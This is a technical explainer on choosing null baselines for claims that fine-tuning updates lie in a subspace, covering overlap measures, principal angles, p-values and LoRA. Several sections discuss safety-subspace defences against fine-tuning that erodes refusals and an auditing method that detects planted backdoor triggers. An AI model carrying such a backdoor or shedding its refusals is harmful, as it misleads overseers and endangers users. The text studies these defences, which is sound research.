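# Choosing null baselines for claims that a learned update lies in a particular subspace

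## What it means to say that an update lies in a subspace

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector of numbers, the activation, by a weight matrix W and passes the result to the next step. Training changes the entries of these matrices. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on, say, medical questions, changes every matrix slightly. The update is the difference between the weights in the checkpoints saved before and after fine-tuning, ΔW = W_after − W_before. For a given activation a, the layer's output changes by exactly ΔW·a. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) base their method for auditing fine-tuned models on this relationship.

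A weight matrix in a modern language model has thousands of rows and columns, so nobody can read an update ΔW entry by entry. Researchers instead summarise the update by its directions, typically saying that it "lies in", "aligns with" or "overlaps" a small subspace, such as the top directions of the original weights, a "safety subspace" or a "persona subspace". This can mean any of four different claims, and the overlap percentage usually reported with it is enough to establish at most one of them.

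### The linear algebra

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin. The reference subspace S has dimension k within a space of dimension d.

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm is the matrix's energy. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into a sum of pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each piece maps one input direction vᵢ to one output direction uᵢ and scales it by the singular value σᵢ. Because the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's, the energies of the pieces add up to the energy of the whole matrix, σ₁² + σ₂² + …. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) uses each piece's share of the total energy to describe how an update spreads over directions. In one fine-tune of a half-billion-parameter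 model, the strongest direction of an update matrix held 4.2% of the energy on average, and it took more than half of all directions to reach 90%.

Projection onto S keeps the part of a vector that lies in S and removes the part perpendicular to S. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning S, the projection matrix is P = QQᵀ. Captured energy is ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖², the share of the update's energy that remains after projection.

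Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, and ΔW has the columns (4, 4, 2) and (−2, 1, 2). Its energy is 36 + 9 = 45. The columns are perpendicular, so normalizing them gives the SVD directly, with σ₁ = 6 and u₁ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and σ₂ = 3 and u₂ = (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Let S be the plane of the first two coordinates. Projecting onto S sets the third coordinate to zero, leaving (4, 4, 0) and (−2, 1, 0) with energy 32 + 5 = 37. The captured energy is 37/45, or about 82%.

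The three coordinate axes capture 44%, 38% and 18% of this update, so the plane of the first two captures 82%. The shares of any three perpendicular axes add up to 100%, so a random axis captures a third on average and a random plane captures two thirds, which makes 67% the baseline for the 82%.

The example projected the columns of ΔW, which are vectors in the layer's output space. The rows are vectors in its input space, so projecting them means multiplying on the right, ΔWP. An overlap figure needs to specify which side was projected, because an update can lie in S on one side and be unrelated to the corresponding subspace on the other.

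### Where reference subspaces come from

- The pretrained weights supply one candidate: the top singular vectors of W, along which the layer already acts most strongly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks steers clear of these directions while supervised fine-tuning targets them. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) measures how much of a safety update projects onto them.
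- Another fine-tune's update can serve as the reference. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version and treat the difference as the safety-related part of weight space.
- Activations give a third kind. The researcher runs prompts through the model, collects the inputs to a layer and takes their principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, do this with harmful prompts, and *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) with activations that reflect general knowledge. Both then place the update in the null space, the directions in which the collected activations have no component.
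- Contrastive directions come from differences between paired activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, feeds a model the same text behind a "reckless" and a "cautious" system prompt and keeps the top directions of the difference.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, has top eigenvectors along which the loss curves most sharply. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) takes as many of them as the classification task has classes and finds that the fraction of the gradient inside their span soon grows close to 1. Here S lives in the space of all parameters at once, and the object inside it is the gradient at one moment, which need not behave like the sum of thousands of steps.

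### Why safety research leans on such claims

Fine-tuning can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) lists several studies that found this, though in its own runs safety generally got worse in the first two passes over the data and recovered in later ones. If safe behaviour occupied an identifiable subspace, an engineer could protect it with a matrix multiplication.

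Safe LoRA is the simplest attempt. It works on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the weights W and learns the update ΔW as a product of two thin matrices. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues compute V, the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones, and project the finished update onto the span of V. If the cosine similarity between the projected and original updates falls below a threshold, they replace the original with the projected one. They explicitly assume that weight space is orderly enough for this subtraction to extract something related to safety.

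Zhang and colleagues instead keep the update out of the directions that harmful prompts activate, so that ΔW·a is zero for those activations and the layer responds to them as before. Whether an update should lie in "the safety subspace" therefore depends on the defence, because the two defences use similar names for different subspaces.

Results for the projection idea are mixed. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, fine-tuned two models on data with 5% unsafe examples and measured the share of harmful prompts the models then failed to refuse. Safe LoRA cut that share from 49% to 4% on Gemma-3-4B but did not help on Llama-3.2-3B (62%, against 61% with no defence). The paper's own method shrinks the parts of the update outside an aligned-minus-base subspace instead of deleting them, and it brought both models below 2%.

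The subspace S may not be a safety subspace, and they themselves call it a proxy. It keeps enough directions to hold 95% of the energy of the aligned-minus-base difference. If that difference is as spread out as Altaf's fine-tunes, S fills more than half of the space. Shrinking the part of the update outside S also makes the whole update smaller, which could reduce harm by itself. However, Llama kept more than half of its gain in instruction following and Gemma kept all of it, which is evidence against shrinkage alone as the explanation. The direct test would be to repeat the method with a random subspace of the same dimension. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran random controls of this kind on related subspaces and concluded that the premise of a distinct safety subspace fails.

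Zhong and Raghunathan use the same algebra to audit models. They take the top 20 singular vectors of ΔW from each of two matrices per layer and look for inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. On models with a planted backdoor (a trigger phrase that switches off refusals), the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered outputs the first time they appeared, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. An auditor who works this way assumes that the strongest directions of an update are the ones that matter for behaviour, an assumption that worked for backdoors.

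### Four claims in one sentence

"The update lies in S" can mean any of the following.

- Containment: most of the update is in S.
- Enrichment: more of the update is in S than chance would put there.
- Specificity: more of the update is in S than comparable updates put there, such as fine-tunes on unrelated text.
- Relevance: the part of the update in S produces the behaviour in question.

None of these four claims implies another. Suppose d = 1,000 and a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 40% of test questions. The table uses invented numbers to show four cases, one per row, in which one claim holds and the other three fail.

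| The claim that holds | Dimension of S | Captured energy | Chance value | Captured energy of comparable fine-tunes | Harmful answers after removing the part in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 900 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Enrichment | 10 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| Specificity | 100 | 8% | 10% | 3% | 40% |
| Relevance | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In the containment row, 90% of the update lies in S only because S is large enough to contain 90% of a random update. In the enrichment row, S contains five times as much of the update as it would of a random one, but the same is true of any other fine-tune of this model, and the behaviour comes from the part of the update outside S. In the specificity row, fine-tunes of this model tend to have less of their energy in S than a random update would, and the one under study has more than the others do. In the relevance row, the 1% of the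 update's energy in S produces nearly all of the behaviour. This is possible because the Frobenius norm counts every direction equally, while the network's output may depend far more on some directions than on others.

An update can lie in a subspace by construction. Hsu and colleagues write their exact projection as V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, without first reducing V to its strongest directions. If V is square and has full rank, this expression is the identity matrix, so the "subspace" is the whole space and contains every possible update. (Their faster variant, VVᵀ/‖V‖, is not a projection, because it rescales each direction in proportion to the square of its singular value.) A claim that an update lies in a subspace therefore means little without a fixed k, the number of directions kept.

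Low overlaps also need a null baseline. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the top eight directions of a safety update with the top eight of the model's own weights and takes the largest of the 64 pairwise cosines. This value is typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The paper concludes that LoRA builds a nearly orthogonal safety subspace, which "explains" why general performance survives. But two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. At d = 4,096, a random cosine is typically about 0.016 in size, and the largest of 64 is about 0.04. A value under 0.1 may show only that the LoRA update has little to do with the top directions of the weights, as would be true of an arbitrary low-rank matrix. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more informative. The explanation of preserved performance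 is a relevance claim, and supporting it would take an intervention, such as pushing the update into the overlapping directions and checking whether performance drops.

The choice of space also affects whether a subspace is relevant to the model's behavior. Nadaf found that projecting the persona subspace out of the activations during training prevented broad misalignment, but projecting it out of the weight gradient had no effect.

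### Null hypotheses and p-values

Enrichment and specificity are comparisons, so they have to account for chance. The standard way to do this is with a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would arise if the claim were false, precisely enough to simulate. For example, the null hypothesis might be that S is a random plane with no relation to the update. The null distribution is the distribution of the overlap measure under that hypothesis, and its mean is the chance value. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

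In the three-dimensional example, the plane captured 82% of the update, compared with 67% expected by chance. But about 27% of random planes capture at least 82% of that update, so p is about 0.27 and the overlap gives no reason to think the plane is special.

For real matrices the null distribution seldom has a convenient formula, so researchers draw from it. They generate B random subspaces (or random updates, or whatever the null hypothesis prescribes), compute the overlap for each, and count:

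p = (1 + number of null draws at least as large as the observed value) / (B + 1)

The 1 is added because, under the null hypothesis, the observed value is one more draw, equally likely to hold any rank among all B + 1 values. The chance that at most b of the B draws reach it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1), as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Without the 1, p can be exactly zero, which is a serious problem when there are many tests. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get p = 0, and no later correction can remove them. With the formula above, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), or about 0.0099 for 100 draws.

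A small p-value is evidence against only the null hypothesis that was tested, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer do they perform significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights.

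The four claims therefore need different draws. Containment needs none, only a threshold stated in advance. For enrichment, the draws are random subspaces or random updates. These take almost no compute, so B can be in the thousands. For specificity, each draw is another training run, and three control fine-tunes cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however far the update's overlap exceeds theirs. For relevance, the quantity under test is a difference in behaviour instead of an overlap, and the natural draws come from removing random parts of the update that are as large as the part in S.

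## Overlap measures and the values they take by chance

The random plane in the three-dimensional example captured two thirds of the update on average because it had two of the three dimensions. In general, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d of an update's energy on average. "Random" here means drawn from the isotropic null, the baseline in which all directions are equally likely. A researcher can draw such a subspace by filling a d × k matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and taking the span of its columns. Aubrun (2021) describes this construction in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*.

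The overlap expected by chance depends on the measure. Two unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space score about 0.004 on one common measure and about 0.115 on another, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing which measure produced it.

### Captured energy

Take a single random direction u and a fixed subspace S. To generate u, draw d independent Gaussian numbers g₁, …, g_d and divide them by their overall length. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution however the axes are turned, so let the first k axes span S. The captured energy is then

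(g₁² + … + g_k²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

The d terms are interchangeable and their shares add up to 1, so each share averages 1/d and the k terms in the numerator together average k/d. The ratio follows a Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2) distribution, whose variance is 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)). For k = 16 and d = 4,096, the mean is 0.0039 and the standard deviation is 0.0014. About one random direction in a hundred gives a ratio at least twice the mean, so a single direction's ratio is notable only if it is far above the mean.

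With k = 1, the captured energy is the squared cosine between two directions. Its mean is 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d, which gives the 0.016 mentioned earlier for d = 4,096. Many widely separated lines can fit in a high-dimensional space. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a theorem by Frankl and Maehara showing that 100 dimensions can hold at least 12,713,167 lines, with every pair at least 60° apart.

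An update matrix has many directions, and its captured energy is an average over them. If ΔW has singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ, then S captures

Σ σᵢ²‖Puᵢ‖² / Σ σᵢ².

Each ‖Puᵢ‖² averages k/d, so the weighted average does too, whatever the singular values are. The rank and spectrum of the update affect only how much individual draws vary around k/d.

Ponkshe and colleagues report this quantity as the "energy-kept ratio". They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and projected the updates onto the top k directions of an earlier alignment or safety update. The retained share rose linearly with k, as the isotropic null predicts, and was the same for random subspaces as for the supposed safety subspaces. By this measure, neither kind of fine-tuning update overlapped the supposed safety subspaces more than expected by chance.

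### Overlap between two subspaces

Researchers often reduce the update to its top directions and compare two subspaces, S₁ of dimension k₁ and S₂ of dimension k₂. Principal angles describe how the two are oriented relative to each other. The first principal angle is the smallest possible angle between a unit vector in S₁ and a unit vector in S₂. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the usual angle between the planes.

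No search is necessary in practice. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. Subspace overlap is the mean of their squares:

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

Ponkshe and colleagues call it "mode subspace overlap", and *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, calls it "normalized subspace similarity". (An appendix to the latter relates the similarity to a standard distance D between subspaces, with a slip in the last step. The correct relation is 1 − D²/p, where p is the smaller dimension.)

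Each of the k₂ columns of Q₂ is a random direction. As in the single-direction case, S₁ captures k₁/d of each column's squared length on average, so ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖², the sum over all columns, averages k₁k₂/d. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives a chance value of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which for a given d depends only on the dimension of the larger subspace.

An appendix to the LoRA paper compares the top four directions of an update with the top 10% of the directions of the original weights, W. The similarity "barely exceeds 0.2", from which the paper concludes that the update does not contain the top directions of W. That conclusion is fair, since about 80% of the four-direction subspace lies outside the larger one. But the larger subspace takes up a tenth of the space, so the similarity expected by chance is 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 at the paper's d of 12,288. The update therefore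 overlaps with the top directions of W twice as much as chance would predict, though a reader who took 0.2 for a low number would conclude that it avoids them.

The baseline also changes when a researcher sets the subspace dimensions by energy. Ponkshe and colleagues keep enough directions to reach a chosen share of each matrix's energy. At a threshold of 90%, two unrelated updates as spread out as Altaf's fine-tune would have an overlap above 0.5, while two concentrated ones would have an overlap near zero. Raw values from different layers or models are therefore not comparable, and Ponkshe and colleagues rightly give the formula for the overlap expected by chance next to the measure.

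Some papers average the cosines without squaring them, which gives a considerably higher chance value. For two random subspaces of equal and fairly small dimension, the average principal cosine is about 0.85√(k/d). For k = 16 and d = 4,096, that is 0.053, compared with 0.0039 for the mean square. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance value by simulation instead. They look for the subspaces in which Llama-3.1-8B represents the parts of an addition, such as "six months after August", and compare the average cosine between tasks with that of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The random subspaces must have the same dimension as the ones being tested, because pairs of 8-dimensional subspaces would average only about 0.038.

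Other papers average the principal angles themselves. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two classifiers on a model's activations, one to predict the correct answer and one to predict the answer the model will choose. The weights of each classifier span a subspace. The mean principal angle between the two subspaces is 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the late ones, while random subspaces average about 88.7°. An angle can look nearly perpendicular and still show much more alignment than chance. The cosine of 80°, for example, is 0.17, more than seven times the cosine of 88.7°. Only the alignment in the middle layers needs explaining, because the angles in the late layers are close to the random average and can arise without a mechanism that pushes the two subspaces apart.

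Park and colleagues also use centred kernel alignment, a similarity index, to compare the activations after projecting them onto each subspace. The index stays between 0.4 and 0.8 in all layers, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. Activations projected onto two perpendicular subspaces can still be correlated, so a large angle between subspaces does not establish that a model keeps two kinds of information separate.

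### The best-aligned pair

The largest principal cosine shows how close the two subspaces come to sharing a direction. It is also the most easily misleading measure, because it is found by searching over every direction in both subspaces.

For small random subspaces, Q₁ᵀQ₂ is a k × k matrix of nearly independent cosines, each of typical size 1/√d. The largest singular value of such a matrix is about 2√k times the typical entry, so the best-aligned pair of directions has a cosine of about 2√(k/d). For k = 16 and d = 4,096, this is 0.125, eight times the typical cosine between two random directions.

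In larger subspaces the entries are no longer independent, and the answer comes from random matrix theory. Let S₁ and S₂ have dimensions αd and βd. As d grows, the squared principal cosines fill the interval between

α + β − 2αβ − 2√(αβ(1 − α)(1 − β)) and α + β − 2αβ + 2√(αβ(1 − α)(1 − β)),

apart from any that equal exactly 1 because the subspaces are too large to avoid each other. Aubrun derives this law for principal angles. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, credits Wachter (1980) with an equivalent limit. When the dimensions are equal, the upper end simplifies to 4α(1 − α).

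At α = 1/4 the upper end is 0.75, so two random subspaces that each take up a quarter of the space contain a pair of directions with a cosine of about 0.87, only 30° apart, even though their subspace overlap is just 0.25. At α = 1/2 the upper end reaches 1, and Aubrun shows that the principal angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°. Above α = 1/2 the two subspaces must intersect, so their largest cosine is exactly 1. A defence that keeps enough directions to hold 95% of a spread-out difference between models is well into this range, so a report that its subspace "shares a direction" with some other large subspace would be uninformative.

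Johnstone's result describes the largest cosine, which a law for the whole set of cosines does not determine. The largest squared cosine stays close to the upper end of the interval, and its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom law. For k = 1,024 and d = 4,096, his formulas put the largest cosine at about 0.864, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. For k = 16 and the same d, they put the median at about 0.115, somewhat below the rough estimate of 0.125, and the largest cosine exceeds 0.129 for about one pair of subspaces in twenty.

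Statisticians know the same effect from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate best with each other. Johnstone shows that the two problems are mathematically the same. With 4,000 observations of two unrelated sets of 1,000 Gaussian variables, the highest correlation would be about 0.87.

The largest principal angle, at the other extreme, is the angle between the worst-aligned pair of directions. Absil, Edelman and Koev (2006) derived its exact distribution in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*, and *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* restates the density in terms of the squared sine. This distribution does not give a chance value for the largest cosine, which corresponds to the smallest angle. The largest angle is a strict test of whether two subspaces coincide but a poor test of partial overlap. For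 example, two 16-dimensional subspaces that share 15 directions and differ in one perpendicular direction have a largest angle of 90°, the same as two orthogonal subspaces.

### Projecting on both sides: the LoRA comparison

All of these measures apply to one side of a matrix. A researcher can also restrict the inputs and outputs at once by computing UᵀWV, where the columns of U span an r-dimensional subspace of the output space and those of V span an r-dimensional subspace of the input space. For random subspaces, restricting one side keeps a fraction r/d of the energy, where d is the dimension of that side, so restricting both keeps r²/(d_out·d_in). The norm is the square root of the energy, so for a square matrix it is multiplied by r/d.

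The LoRA paper made a comparison of this kind in 2021. It took an attention matrix W, with a norm of 61.95, from the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers and projected it onto the top singular directions of the learned update, of W itself, and of a random matrix. GPT-3 has d = 12,288, so the projections onto random directions should have norms of about 61.95 × 4/12,288 = 0.020 for 4 directions and 61.95 × 64/12,288 = 0.323 for 64. These values match the paper's figures almost exactly.

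| Subspaces onto which W is projected | Norm that remains, r = 4 | Norm that remains, r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the formula | 0.020 | 0.323 |
| Random, as reported | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Top directions of the learned update | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Top directions of W | 21.67 | 37.71 |

At r = 4, the learned directions keep 16 times as much of the norm of W as random ones, and about 250 times as much of its energy. At r = 64, the factors are about 6 and 35. This is good evidence of enrichment, meaning that the update's directions are related to W far more closely than expected under an isotropic null. *A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices* (2024) describes the LoRA paper's similarity comparisons in similarly modest terms, as a sign of "relationships" between the initial weights and the learned matrices.

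The comparison does not support the other three claims. Containment fails because the four learned directions on each side hold less than 0.003% of the energy of W, compared with 12% for the top four of W itself. The projection also measures how much of W lies in the update's subspaces, which is the reverse of the usual direction. Testing specificity would require updates from unrelated tasks, which the table does not include. Any update that followed the uneven variance of the layer's inputs might score as high. Relevance is untested because the paper did not change the aligned part of the update and measure the effect on performance.

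The paper nevertheless concludes that the update amplifies features which W contains but does not emphasise, citing an "amplification factor", the norm of the update divided by the norm of the projected W, of 6.91/0.32, or about 21.5. A random update of the same norm would have an even larger factor, 6.91/0.020, or more than 340, because the less an update is related to W, the smaller the norm of the projected W. A large factor therefore cannot show that the update amplifies anything already in W.

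The support for the claim that these features are unemphasised is also weaker than it looks. If the update's four directions captured just 1.5% of the energy of each of the top four directions of W, on both the input and the output side, that alone would give a norm of about 21.67 × 0.015, or 0.32, which is the full reported figure. The table is therefore compatible with a slight lean towards the most emphasised directions, and the twofold enrichment in the appendix also suggests one.

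A separate comparison in the paper gives more convincing evidence about the updates themselves. Training with r = 8 and with r = 64 from the same pretrained model produced updates whose strongest input directions had a similarity above 0.5. The chance value for two single directions is 1/12,288, or about 0.00008, so the two runs evidently found much the same direction. This comparison doesn't show whether a run on a different task would have found it too, which is again a question about specificity.

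### GCPO: mostly outside, and still above chance

A two-sided measure can also count energy that falls inside the reference subspace on either the input or the output side. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in *GCPO* to study reinforcement learning. Their reference subspaces are spanned by the top k input and top k output directions of each pretrained matrix. They split every training step, W_t − W_{t−1}, into four perpendicular blocks, according to whether the input and output sides lie inside or outside these subspaces. Their overlap is the share of energy in the three blocks that lie inside on at least one side.

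The chance value takes one line to derive. The block that lies outside on both sides is itself a subspace, with (d_out − k)(d_in − k) of the d_out·d_in dimensions of the space of matrices. A random step has that share of its energy there, so the chance value of the overlap is

1 − (d_out − k)(d_in − k) / (d_out·d_in),

or roughly k/d_out + k/d_in when k is small. Yang and colleagues subtract this from the measured overlap in each matrix and then average over matrices, which is the right order, because the shape of a matrix changes its baseline. With k = 8, a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a chance value of 0.39%, and one with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 0.98%.

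The paper then reports that an average of 93.8% of the energy lies outside the reference subspaces on both sides for Qwen3-8B, and 97.7% for GLM4-9B. It presents this as agreeing with earlier findings that reinforcement learning works mainly away from the principal directions. However, these percentages do not include the correction, and their meaning depends on k. The paper does not state which k they refer to. Its training method uses k = 8, and its ablations run from 4 to 64.

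| k | Chance overlap, 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Qwen3-8B's 6.2% relative to chance | GLM4-9B's 2.3% relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39% | 16 times | 5.9 times |
| 32 | 1.6% | 4.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 3.1% | 2.0 times | 0.7 times |
| 128 | 6.2% | 1.0 times | 0.4 times |

If k was 8, which seems most likely, a random step would have had 99.6% of its energy outside S, and the share for the real steps was well below that. Reinforcement learning would then have favoured the principal directions of both models, even though most of the update's energy lay elsewhere. For Qwen3-8B, the overlap is above chance at every k the paper uses, and k would have to be 128 for the overlap to be no higher than chance. When S is small, almost any update lies mostly outside it, so low containment doesn't show that an update avoids S. Avoidance would mean overlap below chance, but these updates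 may be enriched in S, with overlap above chance.

Yang and colleagues mainly study how the overlap changes during training. It rises in bursts, and in the runs shown, sustained or repeated bursts accompany or precede a fall in validation accuracy. They describe this as a correlation and test it with an intervention. They took the update at step 150 of a Qwen3-8B run on a tool-use task, multiplied the part that overlaps the principal subspaces by a chosen factor, and rescaled the result so that each layer's update kept its original norm. Accuracy with the unmodified update was 56.89%. Removing the overlapping part raised accuracy, while enlarging it lowered accuracy, with larger factors causing larger drops. The same intervention with a random subspace lowered accuracy substantially less. They report the same pattern for three more combinations of model, task and checkpoint.

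This experiment provides evidence about relevance, which no overlap measure can do. Keeping the norm constant rules out a larger step as the cause of the harm, and the random control rules out a change of direction alone. But the top directions of W may simply be more sensitive, so that any disturbance of a given size changes the output more there. The test sets are also small, with 68 examples for tool use, 50 for mathematics and 17 for programming, so a single mathematics problem changes the score by two percentage points.

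The method the paper is named after keeps every step outside the principal subspaces on both sides. GLM4-9B trained this way scored 74.6% on the mathematics test, against 72.3% for ordinary LoRA. The gap is about one problem, though the scores are averaged over three training seeds. Training inside the principal subspaces gave 62.6%, and training inside a random subspace gave 66.5%, the same as the model before training. Comparing these two scores is informative, provided that both subspaces had the same dimension. The score for training outside the principal subspaces is not comparable with either, because the number of adjustable parameters is so different. With k = 8, confining the update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to a small subspace on both sides leaves 64 adjustable numbers, while keeping it outside leaves 16.7 million. A fairer control for the method would keep training out of a random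 subspace of dimension k.

### Why significance is cheap

Under the isotropic null, Qwen3-8B's overlap of 6.2% at k = 8 would be about 2,700 standard deviations above chance for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This figure is so large because the chance value fluctuates very little when an update has many directions, so it is a poor measure of how strong the alignment is.

The captured energy of an update is an average over its singular directions, and averages over many terms are stable. Let n be the effective number of directions, defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares. An update with all its energy in one direction has n = 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten has n = 10. When the draws are random subspaces, the standard deviation of the captured energy is the single-direction value multiplied by

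√((d/n − 1)/(d − 1)),

which is close to 1/√n as long as n is much smaller than d. If the energy is spread perfectly evenly over all d directions, the standard deviation is zero, and every k-dimensional subspace captures exactly k/d.

In the three-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 21 percentage points, so 82% was unremarkable against a mean of 67%. For a single direction with k = 16 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.0014. For a full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of Gaussian noise, it is 64 times smaller, about 0.00002. A captured energy of 0.40% instead of the expected 0.39% would then be more than four standard deviations above chance, with a p-value below one in 100,000, even though an extra hundredth of a percent of the update's energy in S is too little to matter.

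Real updates fall between these cases. If the strongest direction of an update holds 4.2% of its energy, the average in Altaf's fine-tune, then n is at least 24 and the standard deviation is at least about five times smaller than for a single direction. Drawing random subspaces while keeping the actual update automatically accounts for this. Replacing the update with Gaussian noise gives the same mean but usually too narrow a spread, which overstates significance.

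A paper should therefore report the size of the excess next to the p-value. Two natural reference points for that size are the chance value and the share held by the update's own top k directions, which is the most that any k-dimensional subspace can capture. Suppose that S captures 3% of an update's energy, with k = 16 and d = 4,096. This is almost eight times the chance value, but only 2.6 percentage points above it. If the update's own top 16 directions hold 30% of its energy, S is about 9% of the way from chance to the ceiling. If they hold 4%, S is about 72% of the way, and is close to the best possible subspace of its size.

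## Uneven variance in activations, gradients and weights

Training builds updates from the model's activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others, a property called anisotropy. As a result, almost any fully trained update has more than k/d of its energy in the high-variance directions, whatever the training data contain. This violates the isotropic null's assumption that an update unrelated to S is equally likely to point in any direction.

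### Gradients are sums of outer products

Let a layer compute z = Wa, and let δ be the backpropagated error, the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Raising the entry W_ij by a small ε raises z_i by εa_j, and so raises the loss by εδ_i a_j. The derivative for that entry is δ_i a_j, which makes the gradient for one token the outer product δaᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the input. For many tokens, the gradient is the sum

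G = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …,

which *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) writes as a single matrix product.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of G at every step. The rows of the total update are therefore weighted sums of the layer's inputs (*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, 2021), and the columns are weighted sums of the errors. Momentum changes only the coefficients in these sums, but weight decay also adds a multiple of W.

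The claim that an update lies in the span of the inputs rules out little, because a few thousand tokens usually span the whole input space. The weighting of directions within that span matters more, because directions in which the inputs are large contribute large terms to every row of the update. A subspace built from activations therefore tends to capture more of the update than a random one.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, weakens this relationship. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so the update's rows leave the span of the inputs. On the first step, the division leaves only the sign of each entry. If an input has one coordinate at 100 and 999 coordinates at ±1, the large coordinate holds 91% of the energy in an SGD step and 0.1% in the first Adam step.

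However, Adam does not make updates isotropic. If a row of the gradient has Gaussian entries, the cosine between that row and the row of its signs is still about 0.80. Adam can also introduce a shared direction. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the anisotropy of word embeddings to Adam's individual rescaling, which stops the updates to all the embedding vectors from summing to zero as they do under SGD. For an Adam-trained model, the most faithful null would replace the errors with random ones and pass the resulting gradients through the same optimizer.

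### Low-rank adapters inherit their starting directions

LoRA learns ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. Every row of BA is a combination of the rows of A, so A alone determines which input directions the update can use. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the gradients, which are proportional to BᵀG for A and GAᵀ for B. Because BᵀG is zero while B is zero, B changes first, and A can change only once B is nonzero. LoRA-FA, a variant that *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes, freezes A.

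Two LoRA adapters that start from the same A matrix can overlap for that reason alone. Earlier work had found similar A matrices in adapters for different tasks and attributed this to shared knowledge. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested this explanation by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarization, with the same or different random seeds. With the same seed, the A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar. With different seeds, they had little similarity even when the task was the same. A also changed little between the second step of training and the last.

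The B matrices were more alike than the A matrices across seeds and tasks. Ban and Ji take this as a sign that B holds transferable knowledge. But the columns of B are sums of backpropagated errors, so errors concentrated in the same few directions on every task would also produce some of this similarity.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) swapped the initial values of A and B in RoBERTa, setting A to zero and B to random numbers, and the pattern of similarities also reversed. An input-side comparison of two adapters should therefore use different seeds or use the overlap of the untrained A matrices as its baseline, which is 1 when the adapters share a seed.

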